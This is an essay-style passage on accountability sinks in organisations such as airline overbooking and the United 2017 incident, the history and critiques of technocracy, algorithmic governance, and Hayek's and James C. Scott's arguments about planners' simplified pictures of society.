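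The economist Dan Davies, a former bank regulator, is less confident that blame can be settled. In *the plurality of accountability (sinks)*, he borrows an example from Mark Bovens and Paul 't Hart, the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. One explanation is that the contractor Morton Thiokol disregarded warnings that rubber seals became fragile in the cold. Another is that Thiokol and NASA communicated badly. A third is that NASA had stopped requiring proof that a launch was safe and instead required proof that it was dangerous. A space policy that made NASA compete for money and keep to a busy schedule lay behind this. Davies thinks all of these explanations can be true at once and that the question of who is "really" to blame may have no answer.

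Under Thompson's method, several people can each bear serious responsibility for the same disaster. An inquiry could ask who disregarded the warnings and, separately, who changed the launch policy. But this requires an inquiry, which usually comes after the harm has happened, as the royal commission into Robodebt, Australia's unlawful automated debt scheme, did. In later work Thompson therefore argued for making particular people responsible in advance for how an organisation is designed.

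### The overbooked flight

Davies's *The Unaccountability Machine* (2024) is about complaints that have no effect. He calls an arrangement that blocks them an "accountability sink". One of his examples, which Sustrik quotes at length, is a passenger who loses a seat on an overbooked flight.

Airlines sell more tickets than they have seats because some passengers usually don't turn up. Managers at head office decide how many extra tickets to sell and who loses a seat if everyone comes, perhaps whoever has the fewest frequent-flyer points. They set these rules for thousands of flights without knowing who the passengers will be. On the day, software ranks the passengers and a gate attendant tells one of them that there is no seat. The passenger protests, but the attendant cannot change the decision, and company policy forbids putting the passenger in touch with someone who can. Because the complaint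 goes no further, managers may later see that the flight was full and compensation was within budget without learning that someone missed a funeral.

Working Library's *Accountability sinks* quotes Davies's condition that a sink must "break a link", so that the reaction of the person affected cannot influence how the system operates. This differs from the problem of many hands, because a passenger might find out with one phone call which manager set the overbooking rule but still have no way to make that manager listen. The broken link also explains why passengers are often angrier about overbooking than about fog, since they know, as Arendt would expect, that somebody could have decided otherwise.

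Davies also proposes a "fundamental law" that people can be accountable for a decision exactly to the extent that they can change it. This rightly excuses the attendant, but taken literally it would also excuse anyone who made an irreversible decision. It makes more sense to ask what the person could have changed at the time.

In April 2017, United Airlines wanted four seats for its own crew on a full flight out of Chicago. When nobody accepted the compensation it offered, the airline selected four passengers to remove. One of them, David Dao, refused to leave, and airport security officers dragged him off the plane, injuring him. In *Where Was the Pilot On That United Airlines Flight?*, the business writer William Taylor (2017) asked why the pilot had not intervened. United's own review later found that its staff had too little authority to handle the situation. Both points are probably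 right, since gate staff lacked the power to make a much better offer and those with more power behaved as if the procedure had settled the matter.

Losing a seat was not rare. Airlines bumped 46,000 passengers against their will in 2015, according to Department of Transportation figures reported by Fortune (2017). This time, however, millions of people watched a video of the incident. Within weeks, United had raised its maximum offer to $10,000 and promised not to remove seated passengers unless safety or security required it.

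### Why some sinks are useful

Davies first meant to write a book about how terrible all this was. In Salon's *Why the world stopped making sense* (2025), he recalls spending about a year on it before realising that no modern economy could work if individuals personally made and answered for every decision. To tell good accountability sinks from bad ones, he turned to Stafford Beer, a British management consultant who applied cybernetics, the study of information and control, to organisations.

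Beer relied on a principle from the cyberneticist Ross Ashby, which The Good Men Project summarises as the need to match "variety", roughly the number of different situations that can arise. A controller needs at least as many responses as there are situations that call for different ones. A thermostat that can only turn on the heating is no use in a heatwave. An airline's managers cannot know every passenger's circumstances, so they have to work from reduced information, such as ticket sales and average delays. They also need rules that let staff settle thousands of cases without asking, so some complaints must stop before they reach the top.

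The rules can stop fitting the world without anyone at the top finding out. Beer's model of a healthy organisation includes people who do the work, people who stop them from getting in one another's way, managers who make the best of present conditions, people who look out for changes, and somebody who balances the present against the future. Nehrlich (2024), in *The Unaccountability Machine, by Dan Davies*, explains that the model also needs channels that skip levels in an emergency. At Toyota, any worker who saw a problem could pull a cord and stop the assembly line, but neither the bumped passenger nor the attendant has a similar way to intervene.

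Davies also adopts Beer's slogan that "the purpose of a system is what it does", which is a useful warning against judging a complaints desk by its mission statement. But by that standard, bumping passengers would also be one of an airline's purposes, when it is a side effect the airline accepts in order to fill its planes.

Sustrik gives an example of an accountability sink that saves lives. In 1991 an air traffic controller in Los Angeles, Robin Wascher, cleared a jet to land on a runway where another plane was waiting, and 35 people died. Wascher told her supervisors which plane she thought the jet had hit and later testified in full. Nobody punished her. Investigators could then examine controllers' working conditions, including faulty radar and distracting duties. If she had expected prison, she might have said much less.

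The attendant at the airline gate takes the passengers' anger, but the information goes no further. In Los Angeles, the controller was spared the blame and the information went straight to people who could act on it. Courts are more like the Los Angeles case. Judges should not have to answer personally for the statutes they apply, but the losing side can appeal and voters can elect a parliament that will change the law. A useful accountability sink absorbs blame without blocking feedback. Davies makes a similar point when he tells Salon that the broken feedback link matters more than accountability itself.

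He may be conceding too much there. An airline could listen sympathetically to its passengers and keep bumping them from flights. That would not be accountability in Bovens's sense, because the managers would have no consequences to fear.

Reviewers have questioned the book's proposed remedy more than its account of the problem. The economist DeLong (2024) admired the book but thought it offered little advice on what to do. In New Statesman's *The end of accountability* (2024), Ed Smith was not sure that Beer deserved to be the book's hero. Beer's most ambitious project, a system for managing Chile's economy, was unfinished when a coup overthrew the government in 1973, so it is weak evidence of whether his methods work at that scale. The Niskanen Center's *When politics dams feedback* argues that tangled regulations, which agencies often write for fear of lawsuits, may create the accountability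 sinks in government. If so, better communication would not be enough, and agencies would need to remove rules.

### Can designers avoid them?

Schmitz and Bryson blame design decisions for such failures. They use a similar term, "ethics sink", for a structure in which responsibility is lost, particularly when people treat an AI system as if it could bear some. They describe a democratic bureaucracy as a chain of people who answer to one another and ultimately to elected politicians. The chain works, they say, because people want to avoid losing their jobs or going to prison. Software can respond to penalties too, but its operators can delete that response at any time, so it cannot take a person's place in the chain. They would treat AI like files and procedures, which help officials act but carry no responsibility.

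They set three conditions for using it. Every decision needs a clear and fair line of human accountability, people must be able to verify that the system works correctly, and the system must not damage the bureaucracy's ability to carry out the law faithfully or keep the state stable over the long term. The first condition requires the accountable person to have real discretion as well as being exposed to punishment. The researcher Madeleine Elish calls someone who has only the exposure a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the impact of a crash.

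The gate attendant is a crumple zone created without any AI, which supports the claim that institutions, rather than AI as such, produce the problem. The first condition also suggests how the airline could fix it. The airline could let the attendant raise the offer until somebody volunteers, and make a named manager answer for the overbooking rate. United's reforms went some way towards this.

The second condition helps the passenger much less. The airline can easily verify that its software ranked everyone as the policy required, but the passenger still has no seat. Davies's book gives a similar but grimmer example. In 1999 a shipment of 440 pet squirrels reached Amsterdam on a KLM flight without import papers, and airport staff put them through an industrial shredder on the orders of a Dutch ministry. KLM said that its employees had acted "formally correctly" but had made an "assessment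 mistake". Davies replies that nobody can expect people to follow orders 99 times and then rebel on the hundredth, when they have probably never been told that they may. Anyone verifying the staff's actions would have found nothing wrong, but the staff needed explicit permission to refuse or someone to call.

The term "design decision" is also broad. Davies thinks that managers create some sinks to protect themselves, while others appear when an organisation makes decisions on a large scale. Schmitz and Bryson could reply that somebody neglected to build a channel for complaints. But if every omission counts as a design decision, their claim is true by definition and gives little indication of how hard the problem is to fix.

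Holding someone to account for such a decision may be hard partly because reviewing it is expensive. Stanford Law School's *AI and the Accountability Lag* points out that one more AI decision costs almost nothing, whereas a disputed decision may need someone to examine it individually. Suppose an airline's software rebooks 100,000 passengers after a storm and 2 per cent of them object. If one employee can properly review twenty cases a day, the objections will take that employee a hundred working days. The airline can hire more reviewers, but it saves money if it doesn't. A bumped passenger can at least choose another airline next time, an option that someone refused a benefit by the state doesn't have.

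Schmitz and Bryson accept that good design is not guaranteed. The people who could fix an accountability sink are often the ones it protects, and they may have little reason to act until leaving it alone becomes worse for them than fixing it. United could have raised its maximum offer at any time before April 2017.

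## Does government by experts take political choices away from citizens?

For two centuries, technocrats have argued that many political disputes are really about facts, so citizens lose nothing worth keeping if people who know the facts settle them. Critics answer that a government also has to choose its aims, and that experts who seem to have settled those aims with facts have made a political choice on everyone else's behalf.

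### Government by scientists and producers

Henri de Saint-Simon lived through the French Revolution and thought it had shown what happens when ignorant people hold power. In letters of 1802, he proposed that everybody pay into a fund for humanity's twenty-one most enlightened men, who would form a "Council of Newton". By 1825 he wanted the most important industrialists to administer the nation's wealth. Picon (2016), in *Industrie et régénération sociale*, describes the society Saint-Simon foresaw as a reign of scientists, artists and above all industrialists, whose energy would bring peace and prosperity.

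Saint-Simon expected government by experts to make people freer. He argued that rulers who are told only to make society happy have to choose a direction arbitrarily. If society adopted the definite aim of using science, art and industry to satisfy people's needs, every remaining question would have a demonstrable answer, "absolutely independent of all human will". Giving orders would shrink to a minor police function. In one of his examples, people who take a chemist's advice on which stone makes lime are not submitting to the chemist.

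Later writers summed up the idea as replacing the government of people with the administration of things. Ben Kafka shows in *The Administration of Things* that the phrase goes back to Saint-Simon's assistant Auguste Comte, who meant that laws drawn from the nature of things would replace the arbitrary will of rulers. Friedrich Engels reused it to describe a communist society in which people would manage production once there were no classes left to hold down. The idea depends on agreement about ends, as the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, who credited the phrase to Saint-Simon, pointed out in 1958: "Where ends are agreed, the only questions left are those of means". Saint-Simon thought he had found such an end in the satisfaction of needs, but people can agree on that and still disagree about whose needs come first.

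William Henry Smyth, the Californian engineer who coined "technocracy", saw winning the First World War as a goal the country agreed on. He thought the United States had briefly become a new kind of country when its government coordinated science, skill and labour to win. Private fortunes could not increase the sugar supply, so millionaires and tramps got the same ration. *Technocracy* (Smyth, 1921) proposed continuing this arrangement in peacetime under a National Council of Scientists, "supreme over all other National Institutions". Smyth trusted scientists with this power because he believed they crave knowledge and have no wish to control other people.

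Smyth left the nation's ultimate purpose to public consensus rather than to the scientists. There was a consensus during the war because nearly everyone wanted to win. But he had no procedure for peacetime, when citizens want different things and a supreme council would have to act before they agreed.

The economist Thorstein Veblen blamed business owners for the waste he saw in American industry, arguing that they held back production to keep prices profitable. His *The Engineers and the Price System* (1921) sketches a "soviet of technicians" that could take over. A small council of engineers, advised by economists, would allocate resources and run transport and distribution. Veblen would have excluded anyone trained in business, because he thought such people, however well-meaning, could judge production only by its profits.

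Veblen gave the council three main tasks: to use all available workers and equipment, to avoid duplicated work, and to provide an "equitable and sufficient supply" of goods. Engineers can work out how to produce more milk and deliver it with fewer lorries, but their training does not prepare them to judge what is equitable, such as whether a scarce supply should go first to children, to hospitals or to whoever works hardest. Veblen did not expect his plan to happen soon, since Americans trusted businessmen and regarded technicians as cranks, and most technicians were loyal to their employers.

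### Technocracy Inc. and the energy certificate

Howard Scott, who had joined Veblen's circle in New York after the war, turned these ideas into a popular movement during the Depression. In 1932 he and several engineers at Columbia University began a survey of how much energy American industry used. Scott believed that energy was the true measure of cost, and that no political method of making decisions would work on a technologically advanced continent.

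Under Howard Scott's scheme, engineers would run production and every citizen would receive an equal share of the year's energy in the form of certificates. Shops would price goods by the energy needed to make them. Unused certificates would expire, so nobody could accumulate capital. Scott's associate Harold Loeb promised such abundance that people would work about four hours a day, four days a week. American Heritage's *Howard Scott and His Technocratic Utopia* points out obvious gaps in the scheme. Scott could not explain how to measure the energy in a service, or why engineers with complete power would be less selfish than anyone else. A country also can't decide how many pianos and rifles to make just by knowing how much energy each takes.

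At least a quarter of American workers were unemployed that winter, and technocracy clubs may have had 250,000 members at their height in early 1933. On 13 January, Scott gave a speech on national radio to explain the movement, but he rambled, predicted doom and offered no programme. Within days Columbia had distanced itself from him. His engineering record also counted against him, because government investigators had accused him of waste and shoddy work on a wartime nitrates project. The American Engineering Council called technocracy a hoax, so the movement had lost the support of the profession it wanted to put in charge.

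The movement split in two, and Scott's organisation, Technocracy Inc., adopted grey uniforms and a salute. Jańczuk (2026), in *Threats and Opportunities of Technocracy in the Era of Artificial Intelligence*, thinks that the resemblance to fascism decided the movement's failure. This is a better explanation of why the movement never recovered than of why it collapsed in early 1933, when the speech had already done much of the damage. The movement also competed with Franklin Roosevelt, whose New Deal offered a response to the Depression from elected politicians. Al Smith, a former governor of New York, explained the lack of enthusiasm differently. The World Socialist Movement's *Technocracy* quoted him in February 1933 as saying that the country had just had a government by engineers, meaning President Herbert Hoover's, and had not seemed to like it.

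Scott's failure is poor evidence that expert government cannot work, because he never got to try it. His failure also did little to slow the growth of expertise inside ordinary government. According to The New Atlantis, use of the word "technocracy" declined during the Second World War, just when a genuine technocracy was emerging. Postwar critics worried mostly about this less visible kind, in which elections continue but specialists make more and more of the decisions.

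### Ellul, Marcuse and Habermas

In *The Technological Society*, published in France in 1954, the French sociologist Jacques Ellul argued that the search for efficiency was no longer under anyone's control. He used "technique" to mean every rationally developed method that is the most efficient for its stage of development, so the term covers advertising and office procedure as well as machines. He was extending Weber's account of rationalisation.

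On Ellul's account, once specialists have compared the available methods and found the most efficient one, nobody really chooses. A politician who prefers another method has to defend waste, and a company or country that refuses the better one falls behind those that adopt it. The new method causes new problems, which call for further techniques. Meanwhile, people begin to want whatever the techniques can deliver. A city that once wanted pleasant streets, for example, may end up wanting faster traffic because its engineers know how to measure and improve traffic speed. In his introduction to the English translation, the sociologist Robert Merton described a civilisation that keeps improving its means but hardly examines its ends.

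Ellul did not think that anyone had planned this or that replacing the people in charge would stop it. Herbert Marcuse, a German-born philosopher, did look for someone who benefited. He belonged to the Frankfurt School, a group of social theorists influenced by Marx. Marcuse (1964) claimed in *One-Dimensional Man* that "a comfortable, smooth, reasonable, democratic unfreedom" prevailed in advanced industrial societies. Each step towards it looked sensible, since it seems irrational to object when companies merge into more productive ones or when machines take over painful work. But the standard by which a merger is "productive" takes for granted who owns the company and who works for it, so people arguing about productivity rarely discuss ownership.

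Marcuse's best illustration comes from a study of workers at the Hawthorne electrical factory near Chicago. One man complained that the piece rates for his job were too low. The researchers interviewed him, learned that his wife was in hospital and that he was worried about the bills, and concluded that his complaint was really about his own finances. Marcuse thought this conclusion had a political effect. The man had made a claim about what the company paid everybody who did that job, and the researchers turned it into a personal difficulty that the company could deal with without raising anyone's pay. They need not have intended to help the company, because they were looking for a specific, treatable cause, which a general claim about fair wages does not have.

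Marcuse was less hostile to technology than this suggests. In *An Ambiguous Critique of Technology*, Feenberg explains that Marcuse kept the old Marxist hope that technology could end scarcity, and blamed capitalism for holding it back. Feenberg also finds that Marcuse treated technology as neutral in some passages and political in others. The Hawthorne case suggests one way to reconcile these views. The interview was a good tool for finding out what troubled the worker, but the researchers took a political step when they used it to decide what his complaint meant.

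Jürgen Habermas, a younger member of the same school, distinguished more carefully between technical and practical questions in his 1968 essay *Technology and Science as "Ideology"*. A technical question is about which means will achieve a given end. A practical question is about how people should live together, and they can settle it properly only by giving one another reasons. Habermas considered both kinds of question legitimate, and he rejected Marcuse's suggestion that a freer society might need a different kind of science. He saw harm in governments treating a practical question as if it were technical.

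Habermas thought that this had become normal because, since the late nineteenth century, governments had intervened more and more to keep the economy growing and prevent crises. People judged governments by whether they succeeded, and that seemed to require specialists. Public discussion then had little to contribute, and voters were left to choose between rival teams of managers. Most people put up with this because their incomes were rising. Habermas still wanted experts involved, but in a continuing exchange in which they would tell the public what was possible and the public would tell them what was worth doing. Decades later, in *The Lure of Technocracy*, he raised the same worry about the European Union.

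His version is the most useful of the three for judging a particular policy, because one can look for where someone presented a choice between goals as a finding about how to achieve them.

### Burnham's managers

James Burnham, an American philosopher who had recently left the Trotskyist movement, wrote in *The Managerial Revolution* (1941) that technical experts and managers were becoming a ruling class. He noted that thousands of shareholders may own a large company without running it, while its managers and engineers direct production. In state industries, the heads of government bureaus do so. Burnham argued that whoever controls production will eventually take the largest share of what it yields. He saw the Soviet Union, Nazi Germany and New Deal America as different stages of the same change, and counted Scott's technocracy among the early ideologies of the new class.

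Burnham wrongly predicted that Germany would win the war and would not attack Russia until it had beaten Britain. George Orwell wrote in 1946 that Burnham habitually assumed that whoever was winning would go on winning. Burnham's argument also overlooks Weber's earlier point that being indispensable does not in itself give anyone power. Owners can still dismiss managers, and Hitler and Stalin removed many of theirs.

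Critics on the left and the right tell much the same story of experts taking control, but use it to support opposite programmes. Scott's movement is an early example of a target for both sides. A writer for the libertarian Mises Wire compares it with Communism because it would have abolished money and put all property under expert management. On this view, the remedy is private property and markets. Temple (1944), a Marxist, called it a myth that the technocrats had taken over socialist ideas. For a Marxist, workers still have bosses if engineers are given the factories.

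Burnham moved to the right and helped to start the conservative magazine *National Review*. The language of anti-bureaucratic protest also moved to the right. Graeber, in *The utopia of rules*, recalls that rebels of the 1960s attacked grey functionaries in both capitalist and socialist states. The right then adopted their language to argue for market solutions, while the mainstream left defended what remained of the welfare state. Against this, Radical Philosophy's *Culture and admin* argues from the left that the market reformers' own capitalism is grotesquely bureaucratic.

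Even if managers did gain power, their rise doesn't show whether markets or workers would control them better. Supporters of markets have to explain why a corporate manager is easier to challenge than an official, and supporters of workers' control who will read the accounts. Evidence for either remedy has to come from cases where people tried it.

### Setting a disability benefit

An invented example helps to separate what experts can settle from what they cannot. A country pays £8,000 a year to people whose health prevents them from working. Assessors score each applicant from 0 to 100, and the ministry must decide what score qualifies. Of 100,000 applicants, 40,000 really cannot work, but the assessment makes mistakes. The ministry's statisticians compare three policies:

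| Policy | Unable to work but refused | Able to work but paid | Extra yearly cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay from a score of 60 | 8,000 | 3,000 | – |
| Pay from a score of 50 | 3,000 | 12,000 | £112 million |
| Pay from 60, and re-examine everyone who scores 50 to 59 | 3,500 | 3,900 | £49 million |

Everything in the table is a matter for experts, and an ordinary voter's opinion of the error rates would be worth very little. Statisticians can calculate that lowering the score from 60 to 50 prevents 5,000 wrongful refusals but causes 9,000 wrongful payments, or 1.8 payments for each refusal prevented. Other things being equal, anyone who thinks a wrongful refusal is more than 1.8 times as bad as a wrongful payment should prefer the lower score. Research cannot establish whether it is that bad. It may change people's minds, for instance by showing that many of those refused lose their homes,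 but two people can accept every number and still weigh the errors differently.

The third policy shows how experts can reduce a political disagreement without deciding it. Somebody who wanted 50 to protect sick applicants and somebody who wanted 60 to save money might both accept a second examination, because it removes most of the errors each disliked. But the third policy still refuses 500 more people who cannot work than the 50 policy does, and it requires 14,000 applicants to be examined again.

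Before anyone counts anything, someone must also decide what "cannot work" means. A roofer with a ruined back might be able to do a desk job but have none within fifty miles. Doctors can establish how long he can sit, but whether he "cannot work" depends on what people think the country owes him. If the ministry leaves that definition to whoever writes the assessors' manual and then announces that the evidence supports a score of 60, it is presenting a political choice as a technical finding, as Habermas described.

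Marcuse's suspicion about interests applies here too. The ministry has a reason to count wrongful awards more carefully than wrongful refusals, because it pays for wrongful awards from its own budget, while applicants bear most of the harm from wrongful refusals. Ellul would worry that the office will come to prefer whichever assessment it can score fastest, and will gradually treat a high score as the definition of disability.

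### Delegation and evidence

Defenders of expert administration can accept all of this and argue that it only calls for better procedure. Parliament could define "cannot work", decide how to weigh the two errors and leave the rest to the ministry. If voters disliked the results, they could elect a parliament that would change the instructions. The experts would then act under a mandate that parliament gave them and could revoke. Jańczuk cites the view that technocracy and liberal democracy rest on incompatible ideas of legitimacy, because technocracy derives it from knowledge and liberal democracy from the people. That is true of Scott's engineers, but an agency with a revocable mandate still gets its authority from the electorate.

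In Britain, the elected government sets the inflation target, and the Bank of England's experts choose the interest rate they think will meet it. The law also lets the Treasury give the Bank instructions in an extreme economic emergency. Politicians therefore choose the main goal, but the experts' decisions are still partly political, since a higher rate helps savers and hurts people with large mortgages. Parliament may also come to depend on an agency's experts, as Weber feared. If nobody outside the agency understands its work, parliament may never dare to overrule it or revoke its mandate, even though it legally could.

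Expert government can also give citizens choices. Like Weber, a contributor to Sublation Magazine thinks administrators run a state better than part-timers. When businessmen governed part-time, too much food was poisonous and too many workers died on the job. Market forces didn't fix this, because customers bought what was cheap. People have more control over what they eat when they can trust the label on a tin than when they would need a laboratory to check it.

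The critiques are also hard to test. The New Atlantis' *Confronting the Technological Society* reports Ellul's claim that even if people can govern individual technologies, technique as a whole has outgrown human control. In 1978, Austrians voted narrowly against starting up a nuclear power station that their country had already built at Zwentendorf, which looks like citizens refusing a technique. But Austria built a coal-fired station nearby, and a follower of Ellul could say that one technique had replaced another. If every such refusal can be explained this way, the claim can't help people decide which refusals are worth attempting. Marcuse is as hard to refute as Weber on the steel shell, because he took people's comfort as a sign that they were unfree.

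Narrower claims are stronger because researchers can test them. Jańczuk recounts that in 1977 the political scientist Robert Putnam listed the beliefs that make up a "technocratic mentality", including that technical methods should replace politics, that conflicts mostly come from misinformation, and that productivity matters more than the just distribution of wealth. Researchers can ask officials whether they hold these beliefs and check whether those who do make different decisions. They can also compare what a ministry told the public with the value judgements in its internal papers. Habermas's claim can be tested in these ways, so it is stronger than Ellul's.

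### Livermore's case for friction

The law professor Michael Livermore thinks that citizens would lose something even if a parliament set the aims openly and had software good enough to carry them out exactly. In *The Political Limits of Algorithmic Governance* (The Regulatory Review, 2025), he discusses Albania's plan to remove corruption and bias by letting an AI avatar choose the winners of all government supply contracts, which are worth more than a billion dollars a year. Other critics worry about hidden errors or the lack of any appeal. Livermore agrees that better design could fix many such faults, but his own objection applies even to the best algorithm imaginable.

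Economists often treat officials as agents who should do exactly what the elected government wants. Livermore argues that a liberal democracy needs officials who sometimes don't. Officials argue with one another, demand justifications and slow down orders they think are wrong, and judges block some orders altogether. This friction gives the public time to notice a hasty or tyrannical decision. Software that carries out every instruction immediately would make the state much more powerful and put that power in fewer hands.

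Livermore uses "algocracy" for systems in which algorithms assist institutions that people still run and where they can resist, and "algoarchy" for systems without such institutions. A system can be an algoarchy even if a person is involved in each decision. Workers who click "approve" alone in cubicles have formal control, but no colleagues to argue with and no real opportunity to resist.

Albania is a hard case for him, as he recognises, because its corruption is a real problem and matching bids to requirements looks like a technical job. He replies that even procurement has a political side, because local officials can use contracts to bring a newly arrived community into public life or to build alliances against the governing coalition. An algorithm may not be able to tell this from favouritism, but people may not be able to either, since an official who gives a contract to a cousin will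 probably claim to be helping the community.

Friction also protects the status quo. The Prussian officials who ignored Frederick the Great's decrees against serfdom were resisting a command from above, as Livermore recommends, and the peasants remained serfs. Livermore accepts that algorithms could safely optimise some government functions while others must stay human and inefficient, but he gives no general rule for telling them apart.

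The argument is most convincing where officials learn from the people they deal with. Livermore mentions disability benefits, where faster and more consistent decisions could take away caseworkers' power to respond to a claimant's experience. In the invented ministry, a caseworker who has met the roofer may tell a superior that the definition of "cannot work" is wrong, and if enough caseworkers do, the minister may have to take the question back to parliament. If software replaces them, fewer people will have any reason to challenge the definition. Greater accuracy would not make up for this, because the software would be applying the definition correctly.

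## What goes wrong when planners optimise a simplified picture of society?

A caseworker who has met a disabled roofer knows things about him that no assessment score records. The economist Friedrich Hayek thought that much of the knowledge an economy depends on is like this, and that a central planner can never collect it. James C. Scott added that planners often get round the problem by rearranging people's lives to fit the official records. And once officials reward people for a recorded number, people try to improve the number instead of what it measures.

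### Knowledge that never reaches the planner

Hayek (1945) argues in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* that no single mind knows every resource, every method of production and everything people want. With that knowledge, finding the best plan would be a problem of pure logic. But millions of people each hold only a small, incomplete piece of it, and the pieces often contradict one another.

Hayek concedes that a panel of well-chosen experts may have the best scientific knowledge, but he is concerned with "the knowledge of the particular circumstances of time and place". One of his examples is a shipper who makes a living by filling cargo ships that would otherwise sail half empty. The shipper's advantage over the experts is knowing which ship has room this week, rather than any scientific knowledge.

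The planner could ask everyone for reports, but a central office can use them only by turning them into statistics, which means treating different things as the same. Suppose two depots each hold 500 tonnes of coal, and the ministry's table shows 1,000 tonnes for the district. The road to one depot floods every March. Its manager knows this but has never written it down, because no form has a place for it. A plan based on the table will fail in March, even though every figure in the table is correct.

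Hayek would let people on the spot decide, using prices to learn what they need to know about everyone else. If a tin mine closes, or somebody invents a profitable new use for tin, the price of tin rises and manufacturers use less of it, without needing to know which has happened.

The argument shows convincingly why some decisions have to stay local, but it doesn't identify which ones. Prices also leave things out. A villager who gathers firewood for free has no effect on the price of timber, no matter how much their family depends on the wood.

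### The German forest

James C. Scott's *Seeing Like a State* (1998) is about legibility, his term for simplifying people and places so that a central authority can record and manage them. Governments did this with permanent surnames, standard weights and land registers. Scott regards these as ordinary tools of government, which welfare programmes need as much as tyrants do.

DeLong (1999), in *Seeing One's Intellectual Roots*, complains that Scott's main argument is Hayek's and that Scott barely acknowledges it. That is fair as far as the value of local knowledge goes. But Levy (2010), in *Letters to the Editor*, points out that Scott adds an account of how planners who lack information reshape society so that they can know it better, and to a considerable extent succeed.

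Scott's model for this is scientific forestry, which developed in Prussia and Saxony between about 1765 and 1800. Rulers there valued forests mainly for their annual timber revenue. Peasants also used them for grazing, food, medicines and kindling, but these uses produced little revenue, so officials had no reason to record them.

Wood was becoming scarce, and the officials wanted better forecasts. Johann Gottlieb Beckmann sent assistants through a sample plot with boxes of nails in five colours, one for each size of tree. They put a nail of the right colour in every tree they passed. Beckmann subtracted the leftover nails from the starting number to count the trees of each size, then scaled the result up to the whole forest. Mathematicians worked out how much saleable wood a standard tree, or *Normalbaum*, of each size would contain. Their tables let a forester estimate a forest's yield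 from an office.

The foresters then changed the forest to match their simplified description. They cleared the undergrowth and planted straight rows of trees of the same age and species, very often Norway spruce. The trees were easier to count and fell, and crews with little training could work in the forest by following a few rules.

The first crop was a great commercial success, and the success lasted a long time because spruce could take eighty years to mature. The second crop grew less well. The first had been living off soil that the old mixed forest had built up, and the foresters had removed the dead wood and many of the animals that would have renewed it. Pests that specialised in spruce multiplied, and storms could flatten trees that were all the same height. Scott quotes an estimate that production fell by 20 to 30 per cent over two or three generations of pure spruce. Foresters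 then tried to replace what they had removed by putting up nesting boxes for birds and introducing ant colonies, which schoolchildren looked after.

The case of German scientific forestry is less damning than it first appears. The London Review of Books review of *Seeing Like a State* calls Scott "infuriatingly" coy about whether Germany would have been better off without it, and his own figures don't settle the question. If the first spruce crop yielded 100 units of wood and the second 70 to 80, the average was 85 to 90. An owner who cared only about timber would still have gained over the two crops, unless a mixed forest could have yielded more than that.

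The forests did not go on declining either. Pretzsch, Biber and colleagues (2014), in *Forest stand growth dynamics in Central Europe have accelerated since 1870*, found that stands of spruce and beech were adding volume 10 to 30 per cent faster than in 1960. They attribute this mainly to warmer weather and longer growing seasons, so the faster growth doesn't show that planting a single species was wise.

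Foresters also disagreed more than Scott's account suggests. Jönsson (2024), in *Historical perspectives on forestry science and monocultures*, notes that some were warning about disease and poor soil in German plantations by the 1880s. The Swedish forestry scientist Henrik Hesselman wanted the largest possible yields, but he thought "rational" management meant mixing species to suit each site, and he mocked trees that stood in lines like soldiers. Scientists could therefore use forestry science itself to recognise the mistake.

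The peasants' loss is harder to explain away, because they lost grazing and medicines when the first crop was planted, while the accounts were still excellent. Hayek's remedy would not obviously have helped them, since timber merchants wanted the same uniform trunks as the state did. Scott makes this point more generally when he denies that he is arguing for free markets, which he thinks simplify things as ruthlessly as governments do when doing so is profitable.

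### Four conditions for disaster

A forest that grows badly is not a famine. Scott argues that the worst disasters of state planning needed four things together:

1. The state has made nature and society legible, which gives it the means to intervene on a large scale.
2. Its planners believe in what he calls "high modernism", an uncritical confidence that science can redesign social life. (Writers on algorithms have since adapted the phrase to "high-tech modernism".)
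3. An authoritarian government is willing to use force to carry out the design.
4. War, revolution or colonial rule has left people too weak to resist.

Tanzania is one of Scott's main examples. Between 1973 and 1976, Julius Nyerere's government moved five million farmers and their families into new villages, where it hoped to supply schools, clinics and clean water. As DeLong summarises his account, many families ended up on poor soil or too far from their fields to guard the crops, and crowding spread cholera. Officials assumed that they alone had useful knowledge.

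Two attempts at giant farms, based on similar ideas, suggest that the third and fourth conditions matter a great deal. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2017) quotes Scott on Thomas Campbell, who thought farming was nine-tenths engineering and in 1918 founded a 95,000-acre wheat farm in Montana. A drought and the end of a price subsidy wrecked it, and the banker J. P. Morgan lost $1 million. Soviet planners, who admired American farms of this type, forced millions of peasants onto collective farms and took their grain, and millions starved.

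*A review of Seeing Like a State in six tweets* concludes that Scott should have blamed authoritarianism first. It compares his list of four conditions for disaster to saying that a wildfire needs dry brush, a drought, strong winds and an arsonist. The comparison is apt, though a government must also find people and their grain before it can take either. Another weakness is that Scott drew his list from disasters. To show that the four conditions are dangerous together, he would also have to look for countries that met them and did well. Slate Star Codex suggests Japan after 1868, where a new government quickly and successfully transformed society from above.

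### When officials reward the number

Unlike the foresters' trees, people can find out how officials are measuring them, and two "laws" from the 1970s describe what happens when they do.

The British economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical pattern tends to break down when a government tries to use it for control. Weyl gives the example of the Phillips curve, a historical pattern in which unemployment was low when inflation was high. Governments tried to reduce unemployment by accepting slightly higher inflation. Businesses learned to expect the inflation and adjusted to it, and in the 1970s many countries had both high inflation and high unemployment.

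The American psychologist Donald Campbell argued that the more heavily officials rely on a social indicator to make decisions, the more reason people have to falsify it, and the more it distorts the activity it was meant to monitor. This is now known as Campbell's law. For instance, a benefits office with a target for raising debts against claimants has a reason to pursue people who may owe nothing.

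A high score can mislead even when nobody reacts to being measured. Suppose a ministry scores a large number of projects. Each has a true value V, the measurement adds an error E, and the ministry sees only the score, M = V + E. V and E are independent, and both follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a mean of zero, so the average score is zero. Their variances, var(V) and var(E), measure how widely each one spreads.

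To estimate V from the score, we look for a fraction b such that the remainder, V − bM, has no correlation with M. The covariance of two quantities measures how far they rise and fall together. Since E is independent of V, the covariance of V with M is simply var(V). The covariance of bM with M is b × (var(V) + var(E)). The correlation disappears when these two are equal, which gives

b = var(V) / (var(V) + var(E)).

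With normal distributions, a remainder that has no correlation with M is also independent of it. Its average is therefore zero whatever the score, and so

expected V, given M = m, is m × var(V) / (var(V) + var(E)).

If the two variances are equal, b is one half, and a project that scores 4 has an expected true value of 2. The other 2 points are, on average, luck. A minister who funds the top scorer should expect it to fall short of its score, but it is still the best available bet if the ministry measures every project equally well.

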